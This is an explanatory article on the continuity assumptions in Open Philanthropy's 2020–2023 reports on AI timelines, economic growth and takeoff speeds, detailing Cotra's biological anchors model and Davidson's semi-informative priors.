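# Continuity assumptions in Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines and economic growth

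## Open Philanthropy's question and the meaning of continuous takeoff

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published a series of long reports on the future of artificial intelligence. They tried to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and whether it could make the economy grow many times faster than it does now. Outsiders came to associate the organisation with the view that the rise of AI will be gradual, spread over many actors and possibly survivable. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's guide to the last of the reports, uses Open Philanthropy's name for the whole school of thought that holds this view. The reports themselves may differ in whether they assume gradual progress, reach it as a conclusion or leave the question open.

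### The funder and its question

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025) and reported that it had given more than $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz.

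Open Philanthropy's staff compared causes before committing money, and judged each by its importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and its tractability (how much further money would help). The comparison depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive. Work on AI's risks is urgent if AI will transform the world within fifteen years, but if that is a century off, a grant to one of GiveWell's health charities may well do more good. Tom Davidson (2021) explained in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Open Philanthropy was interested in AI timelines because even a rough one would help it choose between causes.

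Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants in 2019. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and then leader, repeated an earlier statement that more than half of all its capital could well go to improving civilisation's long-term prospects. How to divide the money between that aim and nearer-term giving depended heavily on beliefs about AI, so Karnofsky had set up a research programme called "worldview investigations". Its staff were to choose a debatable view on which the choice of causes rested, examine the arguments for and against it, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky's example was the view, which he had published in 2016, that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036.

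The work went more slowly than Karnofsky had hoped. The questions cut across several fields and didn't fit the methods of any, so each researcher had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any of them. The team had begun with a number of questions about AI risk and dropped all but one, which was whether there is a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. Researchers can answer that question without deciding how abruptly AI will improve along the way, so it takes some work to find where the reports stand on continuity.

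Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, listed four finished reports, and two more followed. In order of subject rather than strict date, they are:

- **World output.** David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a mathematical curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It appeared on 15 June 2020.
- **The brain.** Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation it takes to match a human brain, also in 2020.
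- **Biological anchors.** Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, invited comments on a forecast of transformative AI based on the computation needed to train it.
- **Semi-informative priors.** Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took an outside view, using the record of other research efforts. It appeared on 25 March 2021.
- **Explosive growth.** Davidson asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. This report is dated 25 June 2021.
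- **Takeoff speeds.** In January 2023 Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a model in which AI speeds up AI research.

"Transformative AI" loosely means AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's draft defines it more strictly as AI that raises the growth of world output to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

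Open Philanthropy staff wrote all six reports, and outsiders reviewed the work. Davidson thanked the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, among others, for reviewing drafts of the growth report in depth. The published version links to economists' reviews and to Davidson's exchanges with the sceptical reviewers. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the reviewer Benjamin Jones found the report balanced in its handling of the historical record and the competing growth models.

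Cotra's report was more provisional. Cotra released it as a draft, warned that the numbers were still in flux, and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". When Open Philanthropy published a reading list of its staff's writing on AI in October 2024, it stated that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed. An assumption in one of these reports is therefore primarily its author's, and separate evidence is needed to show that the organisation acted on it.

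### When, how fast, and whether in a jump

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level, for example a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that far exceeds humans or transforms the economy. The shorter the transition, the faster the takeoff. Progress is continuous if it makes no large jumps away from its earlier trend.

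*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of a jump as the number of years of past progress that a single advance delivers at once. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one appeared 500 points above the last, that would be a discontinuity of about ten years. The measure requires some judgment about how to extend the old trend.

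Whether a takeoff looks continuous also depends on what is measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Its makers get a paper into a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The logarithm of IQ rises by the same amount each year, but people living through the second of those years would call it a jump.

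Date, speed and continuity can combine in several ways. AI could arrive soon but develop slowly, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends that combination. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. AI could also arrive late and abruptly, if one insight after fifty years of useful but limited programs led within weeks to a machine far more capable than its makers. A forecaster who expects this could give the same timeline as one who expects steady progress over the same fifty years. A jump in ability also might not bring a rapid transformation. A laboratory might make ten years of progress in one step, and regulators, factories and cautious customers might then take twenty more years to catch up.

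People most easily overlook progress that is both continuous and very fast. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and is well beyond human level within another year, with no break in the curve. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is close in height to the points beside it but the slope is very steep. World output over the past 10,000 years is a milder case. It roughly fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast". Continuous progress therefore does not guarantee time to prepare, and a short takeoff is not by itself evidence of a jump.

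### Slow takeoff, measured in doublings

The word "slow" causes confusion in this debate because writers define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to a summary by AI Impacts, he used slow for decades or centuries, moderate for months or years, and fast for minutes to days. Davidson's three years would be moderate on that scale. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

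World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and so doubles every 20–30 years, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one year, by 100%. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Without that requirement, almost any one-year doubling would satisfy the condition, because output would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, unless it had fallen over the first three.

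Christiano thinks slow takeoff likelier because whoever can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and the slightly worse version would already have large effects. But the definition does not quite track continuity. A reply beneath *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, contains the simplest case. Let human workers produce 1 unit of output a year and AI systems *a* units, and let AI be a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is 1 + *a*. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when

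1 + 3*a* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1.

At that point AI matches human output. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has gone from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff barely counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* = 1/3, and over the previous four years total output has risen by only about a third, plus any growth in human output. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI output grew exponentially at a constant rate throughout. The same reply reports that its writer's probability of a fast takeoff, on the doubling definition, had risen from 30% to 40–50%, while the probability of a truly sudden leap had fallen below 10%.

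Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known advocate of a sudden leap, expects it to be local, meaning that one project will find the missing ingredient and its AI will far surpass human ability within hours to a few years. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten retells, he compares this to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought language and science although earlier growth in primate brains had brought nothing similar. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for using technology, whereas AI developers work hard to make their systems useful and will find any easy gains early. Yudkowsky also doubts that growth figures would give much warning, since regulation could keep weaker AI out of the economy until the leap.

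The disagreement has practical consequences for a funder. If years of visible upheaval precede the most dangerous systems, researchers can test weaker ones first, and funding to help governments and companies respond has time to take effect. If a single project suddenly jumps ahead, technical safety work has to be ready beforehand, and that project's decisions matter a great deal.

### Counting computation

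Much of the reports' forecasting is based on amounts of computation, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Researchers compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁷ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10²⁴.

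Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation, so effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and the next with 10²⁵ FLOP, using algorithms that are three times as efficient. Effective compute rises thirtyfold, from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about one and a half orders of magnitude, with one from the larger training run and about half from the better algorithms.

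A forecaster cannot tell from this arithmetic alone what the next model will be able to do. That also requires an assumption about how ability rises with effective compute, and ability could jump even if spending, chips and algorithms all improved on schedule.

### Input, result or silence

The test for each report is whether it assumes continuity, derives it, or does neither. A report assumes continuity if, for instance, it extends a past trend to find the year it crosses some threshold. It derives continuity if its model could have produced a jump but did not. It does neither if its conclusions would hold with or without a jump, as would a bare estimate that AGI has an even chance of arriving by a given year.

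A model made only of smooth equations with smoothly changing inputs will produce a smooth curve whatever numbers its author chooses, so the curve's continuity is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The author can still learn something about speed from how steep the curve is.

The answer can also differ between quantities within a single report. Its author might assume that the price of computation falls smoothly, take no position on whether new abilities appear smoothly, and leave out economic growth. Calling such a report "continuous" without naming the quantity would attribute a claim about abilities to its author based only on an assumption about the price of computation.

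## The biological anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's forecast compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI model with the computation that the best-funded AI project could afford in a given year. It gives a probability distribution over the year in which the affordable amount first reaches the required amount. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, dates most of the work to between May 2019 and July 2020, from soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 to soon after it released GPT-3. The work grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who had proposed the doublings test for slow takeoff, but Cotra warns readers not to attribute the conclusions to them.

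### One very large model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks in which year a project could afford to train a "transformative model". *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, explains that this means a single model whose many copies would together have a transformative effect. Cotra gives the example of a model trained in 2020, which would have to make the economy double by about 2024. It might do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by acting as an automated scientist and bringing forward some other technology that raised growth within a couple of years.

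Cotra uses this only to specify how capable the model must be. She doesn't predict that growth will jump from about 3% one year to about 30% soon after, as a literal reading would imply. When one of her anchors implies such a jump, she counts that against the anchor.

Cotra starts from the human brain because it is the one system known to have the necessary abilities. In his brain report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith did not address when anyone could train a system to match the brain, but he noted that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, and that Cotra was drawing on his analysis. One way to estimate the brain's computation is to count signals between neurons. Carlsmith put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ and assumed that each fires 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second.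 The figure in FLOP per second then depends on how many operations it takes to imitate one signal. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Human designs may be less efficient than the brain, so she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time covers about a thousand subjective seconds.

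The computation needed for training also depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thinks that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second could therefore have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centres her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

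### The formula and the horizon

Her formula for training compute is

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*ᵅ)

*F* is the number of FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *H* is the horizon length, the subjective time a model must act before its trainers get one useful signal about whether a change has made it better or worse. The bracketed term is the number of horizons, in effect the number of training examples, and it grows with model size. Cotra estimated *K* and *α* from theory and from experiments on existing networks. In one example she sets *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

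That example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People take hours to get good at a new game, so Cotra sets *H* at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model must be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. It needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples, and training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP to the dollar, which she considers optimistic for 2020, that costs $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had trained one, since such a model would not be worth much.

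The same arithmetic applies to the transformative model, which has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and needs roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon length. The total is 2 × 10³² FLOP for a horizon of half a minute and 2 × 10³⁸ for a horizon of a year, a difference of a factor of a million. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She ran the formula on whole probability distributions rather than single values, and her medians are somewhat lower than these totals.

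A model that learns to predict the next word has a very short horizon, because it gets feedback with every word. Cotra doubts that this kind of training would be enough to produce a single model that could transform the economy by itself. Such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and the training methods of 2020 were far from achieving that. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She expects researchers to close the gap by meta-learning, in which training produces a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years, so trainers might have to watch two models for about that long to tell which was the better learner.

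There may be ways around this. People can reward a step now because they know it will help later, as parents do with homework. Trainers might teach long reasoning as a series of short steps, or find that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although games last about 20 minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

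Cotra found no good way to weigh these considerations. In one simple scheme, a fixed share of training goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

### Six anchors

Cotra weighted six hypotheses about how much compute training would require, the "biological anchors". Three use the formula above with different ranges of horizon length. For each hypothesis, the table gives the median requirement with 2020 algorithms, how fast she expects better algorithms to reduce it, and the maximum reduction she expects.

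| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP in 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
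| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't need the formula. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, babies may be born with knowledge that a model lacks, and manufactured things tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. A further adjustment for amounts of computation that companies could already afford raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

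For evolution, she multiplied the about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP a second. For the second number, she assumed that the typical ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time.

The genome anchor also assumes a model that runs on about as much computation as the brain, but training has to find only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Evolution searched over compact genomes, which in turn built large brains, and perhaps researchers can do the same. Cotra was sceptical because, on this reasoning, the video-game learner would cost a few million dollars instead of $200 million, yet nobody had produced one despite various attempts.

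She acknowledged that the weights were judgments. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that the computation it specifies, or less, would be enough. She raised this to 90% for the evolution anchor, partly because of AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution used in a second, so machine learning had already done far better than a rerun of natural selection. She thought someone could reasonably leave 25% outside the anchors instead of 10%, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

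### Prices, budgets and algorithms

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the lifetime median would have cost $100 billion in 2020 and the medium-horizon median $300 quadrillion. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper, willingness to spend grows, and algorithms become more efficient. Lennart Heim explains in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that Cotra multiplies these three factors together and models each as a logistic curve, which rises at a constant exponential rate at first and then levels off.

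For the price, Cotra has the cost of a FLOP halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. That is half as many orders of magnitude as computing had gained in the previous 60 years. Heim lists the foreseeable gains over the next 20 years:

- a factor of 3 from better transistors
- a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning
- three separate factors of 2, which come mainly from spreading development costs over longer product cycles and from economies of scale

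Together they give a factor of 144. Halving every 2.5 years would give a factor of 256, so the trend would hold only with further improvements that nobody could yet point to. Cotra thought such improvements likely and mentioned optical computing as one candidate.

She had little confidence in these numbers. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar quotes her as saying the price forecasts were the part of the report most likely to be knowably wrong. She had not interviewed any hardware experts about them and trusted them only to about 2040. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she would be very excited to see someone work out where and when hardware progress will end.

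Cotra's spending forecast starts from AlphaStar, whose final training run cost about $1 million, the most of any in a published paper. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, which meant doubling the budget about every six months. For 2040, she considered how much a company could raise. In Hadshar's account of the report's final part, Microsoft and Google's parent company each held over $100 billion in cash, and a large technology company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project this lucrative. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would use up much of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires doubling about every two years. After that, spending reaches a cap of 1% of the largest national economy, set with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind, and that economy grows at 3% a year.

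Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She started from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, although a later estimate by Epoch AI put the historical figure at nine months. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody can measure progress on a transformative model before one exists, so gains there have to come indirectly. Cotra also assumed a slower rate and a lower limit on total gains for the anchors that require less computation, because they leave less to save.

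### From one anchor to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and a simplified version of the calculation fits in a small table. The simplified version replaces the logistic curves with constant exponential rates that stop abruptly at their ceilings, and assumes a US economy of $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
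| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4.6 billion | 7 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $22 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the computation required is more than ten million times what anyone can afford. By 2040 the gap is a factor of about eleven. Better algorithms have by then reduced the requirement by their maximum factor of a thousand, and cheaper chips and larger budgets close the remaining gap during 2044. Cotra's own curves start to flatten before they reach their ceilings, so in her model the computation would become affordable somewhat later.

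The same steps give 2036 for the short-horizon median and the early 2060s for the long-horizon one. The evolution median is not reached this century, because even in 2100, 1% of the largest economy buys about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, and the requirement can't fall below 10³⁶.

Cotra did this for the full distributions and combined the results by weight. According to Hadshar, the model gives about an 8% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. According to Epoch AI, the probability reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra reported a median of about 2050, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision, and a chance of about 15% by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten retrospective, describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

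Even in 2020, she thought the estimated probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could hold up a project that had enough computation. She thought they were too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that don't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that all the anchors also assume that nearly all the computation in training goes into running the model. That is reasonable for a model that handles text or code, but it may be wrong if training needs an elaborate simulated world.

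The median date depends heavily on the slopes of the trends. Hadshar kept Cotra's training requirements but derived prices, spending and algorithmic progress from the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. This moved the median date to about 2090. Most of the difference came from slower growth in spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, and from a slower fall in prices.

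### Where continuity enters

Cotra assumes that chip prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency follow steady trends, which she judged the best guide to each. She chose a rate and a ceiling for each trend, and no combination of her settings makes chips ten times cheaper in a single year. The broader framework allows other assumptions. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the method by raising the initial requirement and replacing the algorithmic trend with one for data. A forecaster could presumably also enter a requirement that falls in sudden steps.

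In the report's final part, Cotra separates incremental gains in algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which would take the training of a transformative model from practically impossible to broadly feasible. The halving times in the table cover only incremental gains. A breakthrough would matter most in the 10% of cases that lie beyond the evolution anchor. For those cases she assumes, somewhat conservatively, that no transformative AI arrives before 2100, so breakthroughs add nothing to the headline probabilities.

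Cotra also used continuity as evidence about how much computation is necessary. After building the six distributions, she set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least have had a massive economic effect by trying. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

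She had a related objection to the lifetime anchor as a whole. The anchor implied that AI's contribution to the economy could go from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, with growth jumping from 3% to 30% without an intermediate stage. That conflicts with a general pattern of broadly continuous technological progress, for which she cites AI Impacts' work on discontinuities.

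Gradual progress is a premise in this passage, and it makes the forecast slightly later. If Cotra had given the anchor a weight of 10% instead of 5% and shrunk the other weights in proportion, the probability of transformative AI by any particular year would have risen by at most five percentage points. She also had other reasons to doubt the anchor, such as the amount of data that existing models needed, and she adds that she doesn't think progress is always continuous or markets always efficient.

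The model does not include feedback from AI to research. The halving times for chips and algorithms stay the same however capable AI is in 2035 or 2040, and the spending cap grows with an economy that expands by 3% a year, even if AI is by then doing a large share of the work. Cotra noted that the code-completion tools of 2020 already seemed slightly useful, and she listed finding errors in code and summarising papers among the jobs that near-term methods could probably automate, but the model's trends do not take this help into account. If the help were substantial, chips and algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, transformative AI would arrive sooner, and progress might accelerate sharply in the last years before it. Davidson's 2023 model added this feedback.

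The output is the date on which one training run becomes affordable. It doesn't describe what AI can do in the years before that date, or how quickly the economy changes afterwards. Suppose the run in the worked example becomes affordable in 2044. A model trained in 2041 with a tenth of the computation might be nearly as useful, in which case the 2044 run would be one more step in a long series, or it might lack some crucial ability, in which case the 2044 run would change the world abruptly. Cotra's formula gives the same date in both cases. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky complained that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make.

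Cotra comes closest to describing a path when she compares AI models with animals. By her estimates, the machine-learning models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which she thought was roughly consistent with what people observed. This suggests that ability increases with scale. But someone who thinks the decisive leap came between chimpanzees and humans could accept the comparison, since bees and mice both come well before that leap.

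### Weaker systems on the way

Cotra says more about the lead-up to transformative AI in her discussion of short horizons than anywhere in her calculation. She thinks it likely that networks trained on short-horizon problems, with techniques very similar to those of 2020, could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. Her main example is customer service. Developers would train a language model on internet text until it wrote passable English, then train it further on transcripts of real calls. They would connect it to live calls, with a person ready to step in, and keep improving it by having people rate its answers. The model would get quick feedback on most of what it has to learn, and the calls last only a few minutes. She thinks a similar approach could work for personal assistants, routine programming and fiddly manual jobs in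 factories.

Cotra claims only that developers could probably design such training, and that a large enough model would then do the work. She doesn't say that the training was affordable in 2020, and she gives no date for the 5%. She also doesn't expect an equal fall in employment, since earlier waves of automation created new work as they removed old work.

Still, her figures suggest that useful systems would come first, at least on some of the anchors. If transformative AI requires training on medium-horizon tasks, a model of the same size trained on short-horizon tasks becomes affordable about eight years sooner, in 2036 instead of 2044 by the simplified calculation. If it requires training on long-horizon tasks, the gap is about 25 years. That would leave plenty of time for AI to spread through call centres and software companies before the transformative model appeared. On the short-horizon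 anchor there is no gap, so any early effects would have to come from smaller models. Cotra's calculation doesn't include these gaps, and they are only as reliable as the trends behind them.

She also thought many systems together might be a more likely route to transformative AI than one enormous training run. A model that couldn't handle long projects could still be very valuable if people made up for its weaknesses. For instance, a program could become very good at assessing new companies, which is part of a venture capitalist's job, without being able to maintain professional relationships for years. Epoch AI gives two reasons for studying the single run anyway. A single run resembles the way developers already build the best systems, and because it relies heavily on brute force, the date estimated for it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI might arrive by any route.

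If transformative AI arrives through many partial systems, its effects will probably build up over years, since each system can be used as soon as it is ready. Cotra evidently found this plausible, but no number in her model depends on it.

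## The semi-informative priors report of March 2021

Cotra's forecast depends on how much computation a brain performs and how quickly chips get cheaper. Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe without such knowledge. He imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Once a year, the person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. By 2021 nobody has, and the person must estimate the probability that somebody will by the end of 2036. Davidson chose that year so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 statement.

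Davidson's outside view leaves out what AI systems can do, how they work and what AI researchers expect. The result is a prior, a starting probability that anyone with more evidence should adjust.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His rule of succession then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for another sunrise. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without.

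For AGI, the unbroken run is of failures. Researchers had gone 64 years without building it by 2020, so the chance of another failure in 2021 is 65/66. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule is too optimistic about 1956, and a forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. The rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

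### Four adjustable inputs

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, before any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes is the number of imaginary successes counted before the first real trial. The more there are, the less each failure changes the forecast. Laplace's rule has one.
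- The start date is when failures begin to count as evidence.
- The trial definition is the amount of time, research or computation that makes up one attempt.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures and with *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose the annual chance of success starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction, since 50 failures are not very surprising at an annual chance of 1/100. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1.

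His central first-trial probability is 1/300 a year. After 64 failures the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance that the next 16 years all fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4.2%. More generally, with one virtual success, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*), which here is 16/379.

If the forecaster had learned nothing from the 64 failures, a 1/300 chance per year over 16 years would give 5.2%, so the failures lower the forecast by only one percentage point. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for decades and failed" is a poor reason to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Someone with a much lower probability must have other evidence, or must think that even in 1956 it was reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

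### Why 1/300

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. At 1/1000 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5%, and at 1/100 it is 8.9%. To narrow the range, Davidson looked for comparable efforts.

Davidson gives most weight to a comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 major advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort, or about 1/300 a year. He also considers the rarer developments that transformed work and society. If there have been two in history, and they become more likely as technology advances faster, the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1/130. The best data come from mathematics, where a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but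 Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He also checked whether the same reasoning would give plausible predictions for other transformative technologies. If scientists in 2020 were working on ten of them, a first-trial probability much above 1/100 would imply that implausibly many would arrive within a decade. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

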